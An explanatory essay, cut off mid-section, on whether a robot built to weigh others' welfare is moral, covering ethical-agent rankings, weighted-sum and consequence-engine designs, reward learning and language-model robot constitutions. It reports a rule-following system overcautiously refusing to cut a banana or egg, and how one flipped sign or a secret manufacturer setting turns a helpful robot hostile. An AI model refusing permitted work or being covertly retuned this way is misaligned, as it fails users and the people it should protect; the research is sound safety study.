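# Can a robot built to consider others' interests be genuinely moral?

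## What it means to ask whether a helpful robot is moral

Machine ethics is a field between philosophy and computer science that studies how machines should behave when their actions affect people, and whether any machine could be moral in its own right. Most of the work is practical. Robots share hospitals, care homes and streets with people, and a badly timed movement can break someone's hip, so engineers look for ways to make a robot adjust what it does to whoever is nearby. Philosophers ask whether a robot that does this successfully would be moral.

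A care robot is carrying linen down a nursing home corridor when a resident ahead of it stumbles. The robot interrupts its errand, rolls up beside her and holds out an arm until she has her balance back. If a nurse did this, people would say the nurse did the right thing, and would probably call it kind. The robot achieves the same result with much the same movements. What more, if anything, would it take for the robot's help to be moral too?

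People who think a helpful robot lacks something needed for morality disagree about what it lacks. The Yale ethicist Wendell Wallach, in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009), mentions theorists who think no robot could really make moral decisions, whether for want of a conscience, moral feelings, free will or consciousness. A machine could conceivably gain one of these and still lack the others.

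Some philosophers, including Tomi Kokkonen in *Protomoral Machines* (2020), regard capacities like the robot's as proto-morality, a simpler forerunner of morality like the one humans had earlier in their evolution, and so as a possible first step towards moral agency. Their main opponents answer that the robot merely runs its program, so any morality in its help belongs to the people who wrote the program.

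### Agents, patients and reasons

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly in its own right and, on many accounts, has to answer for what it does. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, describe the standard view, on which a moral agent must be able to deliberate rationally and choose freely, and must know enough about moral concepts to recognise a moral requirement, such as that stealing is wrong. An ordinary adult meets both conditions, but a small child does not quite meet them. A two-year-old pursues goals, sometimes cleverly, and will sometimes pat a crying playmate on the back. But when she hits him, her parents correct her without blaming her as they would an adult, because she does not yet understand the rule she broke.

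A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it can act morally itself. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes agents, who have responsibilities, from patients, who have rights because harm to them matters. The two-year-old is fully a moral patient. Formosa and colleagues give another example, a bear that raids a campsite. Nobody can sensibly blame the bear for theft, but it would be wrong to torture it for fun. A thermostat falls just short of being a moral patient. It has a target temperature, and an open window can keep the room from reaching it, but a cold room is not bad *for the thermostat*.

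Philosophers have usually assumed that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Formosa and colleagues raise the possibility that a robot without consciousness might be an exception, if it could deliberate about moral matters in some limited way while nothing that happened to it mattered to it. Anyone who thinks moral deliberation needs consciousness will reject this from the start. Still, the possibility is a reason to separate the question of whether the corridor robot's help is moral, which concerns agency, from the question of whether anyone owes the robot decent treatment, which concerns patiency.

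A moral reason is a consideration that makes an act right or wrong. The risk that the resident will be hurt in a fall is a moral reason for a nurse to steady her. A watching supervisor also gives the nurse a reason to help, because it could affect the nurse's prospects, but it doesn't make helping right. A nurse who steadies the resident only because the supervisor is watching therefore does the right thing without acting on a moral reason, and might not have helped if no one had been watching.

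That leaves functional proto-morality, which means capacities that serve some of morality's functions, such as adjusting one's choices to others' interests, without the moral concepts or judgement of a full moral agent. *Proto-Moral Machines and Value-Sensitive Design of Socio-Technical Systems* (2025) describes proto-moral capacities as simpler than those morality requires and as having evolved earlier. For example, trainers teach guide dogs to refuse the command to walk on when a car is coming. The dog's behaviour changes with the danger to its handler, though few people would credit the dog with an idea of duty. The reviewer of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls dogs "lesser moral agents" that people trust to keep some rules under some temptations, while their owners remain responsible.

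The thermostat nearly qualifies here too, but fails for a different reason. It keeps the resident warm, which is good for her, and it changes its behaviour to do so. But it responds to the air temperature and not to anything about her, so it would heat the room just the same if she had moved out.

The word "functional" describes what a capacity does and leaves open what underlies it. Writers contrast proto-morality with "true" or "genuine" morality, by which one means morality with conscious experience, another means morality with reflective judgement, and a third means the standing to be praised and blamed.

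### Two scales for ranking machines

Philosophers of machine ethics have tried to clarify this question by ranking machines. The most widely cited ranking is James Moor's, which he first published in 2006 and presented again in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

He put ethical impact agents at the bottom. Their actions have good or bad consequences, whether anyone intended them or not. Examples are a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time and the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, which reduce the exploitation of children as riders. Implicit ethical agents come next. Their designers have built ethical considerations into them, usually for safety or security. Examples are an aircraft's ground-proximity warning and a cash machine that pays out the right amount. The cash machine's behaviour is honest, but it doesn't depend on any representation of honesty.

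Explicit ethical agents can pick out ethically relevant information in various situations, work out what to do and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. In Moor's phrase, they act *from* ethics, not merely according to it. Full ethical agents rank above them. They too make ethical judgements and can often justify them, but they also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). Moor's main example is normal adult humans.

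In his contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), the roboticist Alan Winfield judged the step from impact to implicit agents to be small, the step from implicit to explicit agents much bigger, and the step from explicit to full agents a "huge gulf". In 2009, Moor had called even a sophisticated explicit agent futuristic. Ten years later, Winfield thought engineers had arguably reached the explicit level, but only barely, and he expected full agents to need something close to human-level AI.

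The corridor robot is at least an implicit agent, since its designers deliberately built in a response to the resident's safety. Whether it is also an explicit agent is harder to say. The closest parallel in the literature is a car that Formosa and Ryan imagine in *Making Moral Machines* (2021). Facing a crash it cannot avoid, the car counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer. It follows the utilitarian principle that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, which here means hitting fewer people. Formosa and Ryan class the car as a simple explicit agent, confined to one domain, and think engineers could probably build a crude version of it. If the car qualifies, a robot that weighs a resident's fall against a late delivery seems to qualify too.

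*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) uses a stricter definition, which gives the opposite result. It defines an explicitly ethical system as one that considers questions of right and wrong as part of its decision process. The corridor robot's program may estimate the harm to the resident and the disadvantage of delay without having any category of "right". If so, the robot is only implicitly ethical by this definition.

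The difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents can come down to labelling. Suppose two robots run the same arithmetic, but the programmer has named the result "cost" in one and "moral value" in the other. Both will stop for the same residents at the same moments, so it would be odd to count the second as closer to being moral. An explicit representation of ethics should therefore require more than a name in the code, perhaps a principle that the machine can apply to unfamiliar cases. Even then, the distinction is not sharp. Formosa and Ryan admit that there are marginal cases, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

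Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, who wrote the book *Moral Machines* together, rank machines differently, by their autonomy and ethical sensitivity. Wallach explained to the student magazine Yale Scientific that autonomy is what a machine has the power to do by itself, and ethical sensitivity is the range of inputs it can use in deciding. A hammer has neither, while a thermostat has a little of both because it can sense temperature and switch on a furnace. As both increase, a machine moves from operational morality through functional morality towards full moral agency.

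With operational morality, the moral significance of what the machine does lies entirely with the people who design and use it. Wallach's example is a robot caregiver whose patient refuses to take medication: the designers can see such a situation coming and program the response in advance. Functional morality begins where this foresight gives out. Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine* places the threshold at the point where engineers can no longer predict how a system will behave with new inputs, so that the system itself has to evaluate its options. (Functional *proto*-morality, as defined above, is a looser notion, and a machine could have it on either side of this threshold.)

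The corridor robot's place on this scale depends partly on the building. In a home with one straight corridor, where the designers have listed every kind of stumble and the response to each, it has operational morality. In a crowded day room, the same robot starts to need functional morality, because it has to deal with combinations of people and hazards that nobody listed. The difference between the two cases is how much the designers could foresee, which matters a good deal to an engineer but less to someone who wants to know whether the robot's help is moral. The survey *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* draws the line differently, between ethics that someone programs in and ethics that the system develops. By that criterion, the robot's place depends on whether it learned to stop for people or was programmed to.

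Neither ranking settles whether the corridor robot is moral. The robot fits awkwardly on both, but the deeper problem is that each ranking presupposes an account of complete morality, and the two accounts differ. Moor puts consciousness and free will at the top, while *Specifying Agent Ethics* requires a full moral agent to be able to decide its own criteria of right and wrong. Moor even doubts that the features on his top rung are needed for *doing* ethics. He argues that a chess computer plays well without consciousness, and that what matters in ethics too may be that the machine gets the relevant information and processes it acceptably. If he is right, an explicit agent may have everything morality requires even though it lacks something humans have; if not, it was never doing ethics. He could leave this open because his aim was to recommend a target for engineers, and explicit agents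 seemed to him ambitious enough to be interesting but still possible to build.

### Behaviour, motive and accountability

The question is confusing partly because people use the word "moral" for at least three things. They may mean that the robot behaves well, that it acts from a moral motive, or that others can hold it to account. In ordinary life, a person can meet some of these standards but not others. A nurse who helps because her supervisor is watching behaves well from a poor motive. A child who hurts her fallen grandmother's shoulder by tugging at her arm to help her up has a good motive but behaves badly, and nobody holds her to account.

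Behaviour is the easiest of the three to test. Moor proposes testing it empirically, one domain at a time, by comparing the robot's decisions with those of competent humans, or by asking the robot to justify its decisions and judging the justifications. A robot might be good at steadying residents but bad at deciding whether to report that one of them has been drinking. Good results would still not show that the robot should have the job. Moor points out that even if a robot were competent to choose a resident's dinner, the resident would still be entitled to choose it herself.

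Accountability concerns what happens after a robot acts, especially when something goes wrong. If the corridor robot knocks the resident over, its owners can repair or reprogram it, and Moor accepts calling the robot causally responsible in that sense, as a faulty valve might be responsible for a flood. But the robot is not to blame. *Specifying Agent Ethics* holds the developer or whoever deploys the system responsible. Kokkonen's essay for the Kone Foundation, *Can a robot act ethically?* (2016), suggests that responsibility could lie with the programmer, the user, both, or no one. In a passage quoted in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review, Wallach and Allen treat accountability as important but say it does not solve the technical problem of building a machine that can assess its effects on sentient beings and choose accordingly. The reviewer disagrees with them about the engineering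 because arrangements for responsibility can determine what engineers should build, as with the black box, which aircraft carry because somebody will want to know who was at fault.

Motive is the hardest, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a robot has one. Saying that the robot stopped because it wanted to keep the resident from falling is useful, since it lets us predict that the robot will stop for the next resident too. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining a system the intentional stance. We treat the system as if it had beliefs and desires, and check whether the predictions are correct. Moor recommends the stance for explicit ethical agents, but adds that one can adopt it purely as a tool, as computer users do when they say that a word processor "believes" a word is misspelt. So when he writes that such robots act from ethics, he may be claiming only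 that this is a good way to predict them. But when the nurse's colleagues say that she stopped because she wanted to help, they mean something about her that could be false even if every prediction came true.

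## How a robot is built to take others' interests into account

Whatever one says about the corridor robot's motives, something in its program has to connect the resident's stumble with the robot's wheels. Engineers can give her welfare a weight in the robot's choice, have the robot simulate what its actions will do to her, train it with rewards that depend partly on how others fare, or give it written rules and let a language model apply them. (A few researchers have tried artificial pain instead, or let helping evolve over generations of simulated robots.)

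Much of this work predates today's AI. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues searched the literature for *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) and found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, few of which were robots with bodies. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (2017), Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that they knew of only two earlier projects that had put moral principles into real robots, one of which was Winfield's own.

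### A weight on the resident's welfare

The simplest design is a sum:

score = task value + *w* × change in the other's welfare

The robot starts with a list of possible actions. For each one it needs two numbers: how much the action advances its errand, and how much better or worse off the action leaves the other person. The program multiplies the second number by *w*, the other-regarding weight, and adds the result to the first. The robot then takes the action with the highest score.

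Suppose the resident stumbles, and the robot can continue with the linen, stop and help, or barge past her. Continuing is best for the errand, but she will probably fall. Barging past is even worse for her, and it is worse for the errand than continuing because some of the linen ends up on the floor.

| Option | Task value | Resident's welfare | Score if *w* = 0 | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = −1 |
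|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | −8 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Stop and help | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Barge past | 7 | −15 | 7 | −8 | 22 |

The robot continues its task when *w* = 0, because the resident's harm has no weight, and stops to help when *w* = 1. The two options tie when 10 − 8*w* = 6, so *w* = 0.5. Helping gives up 4 points of task value and spares the resident 8 points of harm, so the robot helps when each point of her harm counts for more than half a point of task value.

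Barging past can't win with any positive weight, because it is worse than continuing on both counts. But a negative weight turns her harm into a gain, and with *w* = −1 the robot barges past. (It starts to prefer this to continuing once *w* drops below about −0.43.)

Helping scores 0 for the resident because the table measures her welfare against how she was before she stumbled. If the table instead measured it against what happens when the robot continues, helping would score +8, continuing 0 and barging past −7. This adds 8 to every score, so the robot would make the same choice.

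The design fails most easily when its estimates are wrong. Suppose the −8 comes from a 40% chance of a fall that would harm the resident by 20 points. If a badly placed camera leads the robot to estimate the chance at 15%, it calculates an expected harm of only 3 points. Continuing then scores 7 even with *w* = 1, so the robot continues, and an observer couldn't tell whether the cause was a low *w* or the camera.

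Adding up welfare across people causes a different problem. If stopping would block the corridor for ten visitors and take half a point from each of them, helping scores 6 − 5 = 1 and continuing scores 2, so ten small delays outweigh a probable fall. A designer could fix this by ignoring small harms or giving injuries extra weight, but the robot would then need more than one simple *w*.

There is also no natural unit for comparing points for linen with points for the resident's hip. If the designer measured welfare on a scale with numbers twice as large, *w* would have to be half as big to produce the same behaviour. So *w* = 1 doesn't mean that the robot gives the resident equal consideration. Whatever the value of *w*, the robot can only choose actions on its list, so it won't call a nurse if nobody gave it that option.

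### Simulating what will happen to people

The weighted sum takes the −8 as given, but a robot in a real corridor has to work it out. The robot in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) does this with a "consequence engine", a simulator that models the robot and its surroundings, including anyone else who is moving about. The engine takes everyone's current position and direction, simulates each of the robot's possible next actions in turn, and predicts where each action would leave the robot and the other person. A separate part of the program grades each predicted outcome for danger, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). The robot's ordinary controller then acts on the results.

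Their example has a robot and a human both heading towards a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the robot goes right, it collides with the human at low speed and stops her before she reaches the hole. The program picks the action that leaves her in the least danger, unless she is equally safe whatever the robot does, in which case it picks an action that is safe for the robot. Here her danger depends on what the robot does, so it goes right.

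A weighted sum would also have counted the robot's own danger, so the robot would have intercepted her only if *w* was above two-thirds. But the rule lets any difference in the human's safety override everything on the robot's side, as if *w* were enormous. Taken literally, it would require the robot to go into the hole even if that only spared her a bruise.

Winfield and colleagues tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots common in laboratories. One of them, the A-robot (A for Asimov), had the consequence engine. Another, the H-robot, stood in for the human. It drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles, but could not detect the hole. The hole was a virtual 60 cm square in a 220 by 180 cm arena, and an overhead tracking system supplied the robots' positions. The simulator ran on a laptop about 600 times faster than real time, so every half-second the engine could simulate about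 30 possible actions, looking 10 seconds ahead for each.

For the real robots, the researchers replaced the simple danger table with something closer to a weighted sum. One term drew the A-robot towards its own goal, and a stronger term drew it towards another robot whenever the simulation predicted danger for that robot.

Alone in the arena, the A-robot always avoided the hole. When the researchers added an H-robot heading for the hole, the A-robot left its route and cut across the H-robot's path. This triggered the H-robot's obstacle avoidance and made it turn away in every run. The A-robot then resumed its errand.

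The results were much worse when two H-robots headed for the hole at once. In a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield (2014) reported 33 runs. The A-robot saved one H-robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. In those 14 runs it had time to save one, but it would start towards one H-robot, recalculate, turn towards the other and arrive too late for either.

Winfield called this dithering, though when a reader objected that the robot had no mind to make up, he agreed that he had used "a bit too much anthropomorphic licence". It happens because the engine starts afresh every half-second and nothing in the program makes it stick with its last choice. When the two H-robots are in nearly equal danger, tiny changes in position can therefore reverse the result. Raising the weight on others' welfare wouldn't help, because it would apply equally to both H-robots. A small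 penalty for changing course would probably help. Another reader pointed out that Asimov's fictional robots solve the problem by choosing at random and then keeping to the choice.

The researchers deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the H-robots. Winfield explained that they wanted to see what the robot did in a balanced dilemma, and that ethicists, not engineers, should write such a rule. The 14 failures are therefore poor evidence of how well a finished rescue robot would perform, but they do show that a program can give heavy weight to other people's safety and still fail to protect them.

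Vanderelst and Winfield later repeated the tests with NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. Winfield (2018) reported in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* that the robot intervened successfully in all five trials with one stand-in. With two stand-ins, it changed course from one to the other in three of five trials.

These robots use a very crude model of the human, predicting that she will keep going in the same direction at the same speed unless something gets in her way. That is reasonable for someone looking at a phone, but it fails when the other party is also predicting and adjusting. Winfield describes five runs in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other head-on. In one run, each predicted that the other would go straight, and both turned into the same space. They dodged back and forth, as people do in corridors, before they got past each other.

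In some versions of the NAO experiment, the robot called out "danger!" to the stand-in. If the stand-in answered that it understood, the robot reclassified it from irresponsible to responsible and let it carry on towards the danger. This small addition to the program matters in a care home, where a resident may have seen a wet floor and want to cross it anyway.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this amounts to explicit ethics in Moor's sense. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield argued that his robot qualifies because it models the consequences of its actions and applies ethical rules to them, though he also called it an "ethical zombie". In *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (2017), the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey thought it was closer to Moor's cash machine, because it handles only one kind of situation and can't justify what it does.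 Winfield accepts that his robot can't give justifications, so he and Sharkey agree about what it does but disagree about how much a robot must do to count as explicitly ethical.

### How one changed line made the robot hostile

A robot that can predict what will help someone can also predict what will hurt them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed how little has to change for a robot to go from helping to harming. They imagined a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, with a robot assistant that can see which cup hides the ball. In the laboratory, two NAO robots played the assistant and the woman, and two marked spots on the floor served as the cups. The robot playing the woman headed for one of the spots without knowing which was correct, while the assistant knew.

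About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, going to the left spot, going to the right spot, pointing left and pointing right. It used the woman's direction of movement to guess where she was going, and assumed that she would always follow if it pointed. For each action, it predicted where both of them would end up and gave each position a desirability value between 0 and 1, based on its distance from the wrong spot. A position on the wrong spot got about 0.08, one 25 cm away got 0.5, and one a metre away got more than 0.99.

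A single line of code then combined the two values, and the researchers wrote it in three ways:

- The ethical robot used only the woman's value. It left her alone when she was heading for the correct spot and waved her over when she wasn't.
- The competitive robot used only its own value. It went to the correct spot itself, whatever she was doing, and sometimes blocked her way.
- The aggressive robot used the woman's value with a minus sign in front. It pointed her away from the correct spot, and did nothing if she was already going wrong.

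The aggressive version is the corridor robot with *w* = −1, except that it has no errand of its own. It never went to the correct spot and gained nothing from her loss. The ethical version differs slightly from the corridor robot with *w* = 1 because it ignores its own outcome altogether, which is easier to do in a game than when the robot has linen to deliver.

Vanderelst and Winfield called the result "hardly surprising", and mathematically it isn't. They plotted three repetitions of each case, which is enough to show that the change works on real machines but not how often anyone would make it. The experiment does show that the aggressive robot can use the same prediction and the same knowledge of the other person's goals as the ethical robot, so nobody has to teach it anything more about the woman.

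In the 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield advocated ethical robots, provided that laws and oversight came with them. In the 2018 version, they doubted that engineers should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots, such as driverless cars, at all. They worried that a car whose conduct depends on a few explicit rules gives hackers a small, convenient target. They accepted that people can also hack cars without such rules, but thought those cars would be much harder to turn into weapons.

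A robot with no model of the resident can't use one to work out how to hurt her, but it also can't steady her. Whether it is better to leave the model out depends on how likely tampering is and how often the help would matter, and the experiment didn't measure either.

### Learning from rewards that include other people

In the designs so far, a programmer writes the rule that turns predictions into choices. In reinforcement learning, the programmer writes a reward instead. The system tries actions, usually in a simulation, receives a number as its reward after each one, and gradually learns to behave in ways that bring more reward in the long run. If the reward depends only on the system's own success, it learns to ignore everyone else unless they get in its way. So researchers have tried including other people's outcomes in the reward.

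Edward Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had used to explain why people turn down unfair offers. With two parties, it is:

reward = own payoff − α × (how far behind the other I am) − β × (how far ahead I am)

At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. The α penalty works like envy and the β penalty like guilt. When there are more than two parties, the formula averages the gaps. Hughes and colleagues also smoothed payoffs over time, since players can earn points at slightly different times without any unfairness.

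The tests used simple video games in which groups of learning agents collect apples. In one game, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Purely selfish agents tend to stay in the orchard and wait for others to clean, until there is little left to eat. Agents with the guilt term learned to clean, because eating while others worked immediately reduced their reward. In another game, the apples stop growing back if the group picks too many. The envy term helped more here, because it gave agents a reason to penalise those who took too much.

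The formula suits the corridor robot less well than it suits players who collect the same kind of apple. Treat the robot's task value and the resident's welfare as payoffs on one scale, and leave envy out. The gap is 18 points if the robot continues and 6 if it helps, so continuing scores 10 − 18β and helping scores 6 − 6β. The robot therefore helps once β is above one-third. Now suppose that it can't reach her in time and can only continue or switch itself off. If switching off gives it 0 while she still loses 8, a robot with β above 1 will switch itself off, which narrows the gap but leaves her no better off. Fehr and Schmidt kept β below 1 for people because hardly anyone throws money away just to be less far ahead. The weighted sum avoids this problem because it counts the resident's welfare, not how she compares with the robot.

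In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari and colleagues (2022) gave an agent its usual reward plus a term for how well others can expect to do after it has acted. This term can account for harms that don't show up immediately. For example, a robot might deliver its linen perfectly but leave the trolley across a doorway, where it hurts nobody at the time but stops the next resident with a walking frame from getting through. To count that harm, the agent needs some idea of what other people will want to do later, which the designers supply as a range of possible goals with probabilities attached. The robot may well block the door of a resident who goes out to the garden at six in the morning if nobody included her in that range.

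More recent work ranks moral norms instead of adding up welfare. In *MoralityGym*, Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 98 small game worlds based on the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether to sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. The designer lists norms in order of importance, and the program weights them so that a noticeable improvement on a higher norm outweighs any improvement on the ones below it.

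In one of these worlds, five people will die if the agent does nothing and three will die if it flips a switch. The agent can also push a bystander onto the track, which kills him but saves the rest. There are two norms, one against harming somebody by direct personal action and one against deaths in general. If the designer ranks the norm against personal harm first, that norm gets a weight of 200 and the other gets 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, flipping the switch then scores about 0.997, doing nothing 0.995 and pushing 0.004. If the designer reverses the order, pushing scores highest, at about 0.80, and flipping the switch scores 0.40. The dilemma is the same in both cases, so the agent that scores best is the one that agrees with the designer about which norm comes first.

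Rosen and colleagues object that existing methods reduce moral reasoning to a single number or a yes-or-no limit. Their own measure also produces a single number, but one can see which norm it came from, which makes it easier to dispute. They tried standard "safe" learning methods, which seek reward while keeping specified penalties under a limit, and report that these had serious limitations in moral dilemmas. So specifying what a robot should care about doesn't guarantee that training will make it behave accordingly.

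### Robots that follow written rules

In 2009, roboticists dismissed the idea of programming Asimov's laws because the laws were in English, according to *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). Language models removed that obstacle. In this Google DeepMind project, the researchers worked with robot "constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language placed before whatever the robot's operators ask the model.

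The model receives the constitution, a camera image, a description of the situation and a proposed instruction, and determines whether the instruction violates the constitution. It can also give a reason, cite the relevant rule and suggest a better instruction. In one example, a robot chef has a customer waiting, and the proposed instruction is to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, marked this as a violation, cited a rule about fire hazards and proposed turning the stove off first.

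For the corridor robot, the proposed instruction might be to continue past the stumbling resident. One of the constitutions in the study has a rule that puts other people's safety and well-being ahead of the robot's goals, so the model should object and suggest steadying her. The constitution contains no *w*, but this rule has the same effect as a large one. The robot also has to submit the right thing for checking. A check that examines only new instructions could stop the robot from pushing past her, but if "carry on" never counts as an instruction, it won't be checked, and the robot will leave her to fall while following its rules exactly.

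Sermanet and colleagues used AI models to generate most of the rules in their constitution. They took ordinary images from robots and people doing household and office tasks, had a model suggest a dangerous addition, such as a small child next to the robot, and had an image generator paint it in. The model then described situations that might fit the new picture, good and bad things to do in them, and rules that would prevent the bad ones. A merging step added a rule only if it covered something new and didn't conflict with the others.

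In another step, the model looked for exceptions to a rule. For example, Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which could stop a robot surgeon from making the first cut in a life-saving operation. The model generated a case like this, amended the rule to handle it (here, by telling the robot to minimise harm) and then looked for cases where the amended rule failed.

To test the constitutions, the team built the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains questions about the altered images, accidents based on American emergency-room records, and ethical dilemmas. People voted on which actions were undesirable, and a constitution's score is how often the model's answers agree with theirs. The team also ran an "adversary" version, prompting the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution strictly. The aim was to show how much of the good behaviour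 came from the rules and how much from the model.

| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The headline result of 84.3% is the average in the bottom row. Most of the improvement over the 58.6% for no constitution comes from the adversary test. In normal use, the long constitution adds about four points, and a constitution of two short rules does slightly better. Even those four points are hard to interpret, because without a constitution there was nothing to violate, so the team asked the model whether the instruction was undesirable. That question is vaguer and puts the model without a constitution at a disadvantage.

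The long constitution is most useful when something has gone wrong with the model. A model that has good and bad reversed gets little help from "be a good person", but it can still apply "do not leave the fenced area". However, the constitution is nearly 300,000 characters long, so few people will ever read it. Its length also slows the robot down, which is a problem when a resident is already falling.

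Adding rules didn't always help. On the accident questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people 89.7% of the time with no constitution and 87.6% with Asimov's Three Laws. A generated constitution of six rules raised agreement to 94.7%. Google has since replaced this model, and a newer one might need the rules less.

The mistakes in live demonstrations differed in kind from Winfield's. The system correctly refused to let someone use a knife on a hand, but it also refused to let someone cut a banana, because a rule required care with fragile items. It objected to cutting an egg on the grounds that the egg was a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues declined to call this an error, since some people think it wrong to use animals for food. They concluded that interpreting rules takes common sense and that people should review every constitution before a robot uses it. They also said that their own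 constitutions were for research, not for any robot that must guarantee safety. The benchmark mostly grades answers to questions, so a model can do well on it by answering that someone should steady the resident, even if the robot it controls would arrive too late.

### Where the welfare number comes from and who sets the weight

Each of these systems measures something its designer expects to go along with welfare, rather than welfare itself. Winfield's robot checked whether a simulated path ended in a hole. The shell-game assistant measured distance from a spot on the floor, and nothing in its program represented money or disappointment. In the game worlds, the measure is apples or a marker showing whether a character has been harmed. A constitution depends on the model's interpretation of a scene, which is checked against the votes of people who looked at a picture of it.

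Better stand-ins are possible for narrow jobs. Vanderelst and Winfield mention RIBA, a nursing robot that uses a model of the human body to estimate how comfortable a patient is while it lifts her out of bed. They thought that modelling the human might be the hardest part of the design, but that the model needs only as much detail as the robot's job requires. Sharkey is less hopeful. She asks how a robot could recognise harm, given that people can suffer emotional upset and psychological trauma as well as injuries, and that some of the damage shows up only much later. For example, if the corridor robot's model covers only broken bones, the robot would rate grabbing the resident in front of her visitors to prevent a fall as a complete success, even if it humiliated her.

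People also decide how much weight the robot gives to others' interests. The programmers of Winfield's robot set its preferences in advance. *MoralityGym* leaves the ranking of norms to the designer. Sermanet and colleagues expect whoever runs the robot to edit its constitution, because a factory may want its robots to freeze when people come near, while a hospital needs them to keep working.

Vanderelst and Winfield worry that a manufacturer could secretly set a robot to favour the company's profits, which they compare to Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests. They also worry that a user or support engineer could choose a bad setting, by mistake or on purpose. They recommend preventing users from adjusting the robot's ethics. They also consider encrypting the rules or having the robot confirm them with a secure server, but doubt that this would stop a determined hacker.

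Locking *w* wouldn't be enough, because the robot's choice also depends on the task values. Suppose the laundry keeps running late and a manager raises the value of continuing from 10 to 15. With *w* still at 1, continuing now scores 7 and helping scores 6, so the robot leaves the resident to fall even though nobody has changed its ethics settings.

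## Helpful behaviour, altruism and concern for others

A robot that leaves its linen to steady a resident changes its behaviour to benefit someone else. People might call a nurse altruistic for doing the same, but "altruistic" has at least three meanings, and the robot fits some more easily than others.

In biology, an act is altruistic if it lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's. Fitness is roughly the number of descendants an organism will have. A standard example is a sterile worker ant that spends its life feeding the queen's young. Behavioural altruism means benefiting someone else to one's own disadvantage, with no foreseeable benefit in return. Psychological altruism means wanting another's good for its own sake.

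The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued that biological and psychological altruism can each occur without the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains. An organism needs no mind to be a biological altruist, because biological altruism depends only on how behaviour affects numbers of descendants. A father who wants his daughter to be happy for her own sake is a psychological altruist, even though looking after her usually raises his reproductive fitness. The encyclopedia's general entry on altruism gives the example of a mother bear that risks her life for her cubs. Her behaviour benefits them, but that doesn't establish that she acts for their sake.

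The corridor robot has no descendants, so biological altruism doesn't apply to it. Behavioural altruism seems closer, because stopping lowers the robot's task value by 4 points in the scoring formula, but those points represent the nursing home's interest in clean linen. A late delivery is no worse for the robot than a cold room is for a thermostat. The philosopher Grant Ramsey describes a looser notion, "helping altruism", which requires that someone else benefits but not that the helper loses anything. The robot meets that standard, but so does an automatic door that stays open for a slow walker.

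Psychological altruism is harder to assess because it depends on why the helper wants to help. A psychological altruist has an ultimate desire for another's good, which means she doesn't desire it merely as a means to something else. A nurse who helps only because her supervisor is watching has an instrumental desire to help. She wants to impress him, and she would no longer want to help if she learned that he didn't care.

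In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2012) defines psychological altruism in a way meant to cover apes as well as people. He compares two nearly identical situations, only one of which includes another animal. When the other animal is present, an altruist's wishes, emotions or intentions move closer to those it perceives in that animal, and not because it expects this to get it what it wanted when alone. The last condition excludes a chimpanzee that gives up some fruit today only to get more tomorrow.

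The corridor robot meets more of this definition than one might expect. It delivers linen when the corridor is empty and stops when a resident stumbles, even though stopping never speeds up the delivery. But it responds to an estimate of her welfare rather than to what she wants, so if she is lowering herself to the floor to look for an earring, it may pull her back up.

It is also unclear whether the robot has any wishes to adjust, because ranking options may not amount to wanting anything. The formula and its *w* stay the same whether or not the resident is there, and only the ranking of the robot's options changes. That alone shouldn't count against the robot having wishes, because a nurse who always cares about the residents can acquire a new desire to grab one resident's arm without changing what she ultimately cares about.

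### Robots that evolved to share food

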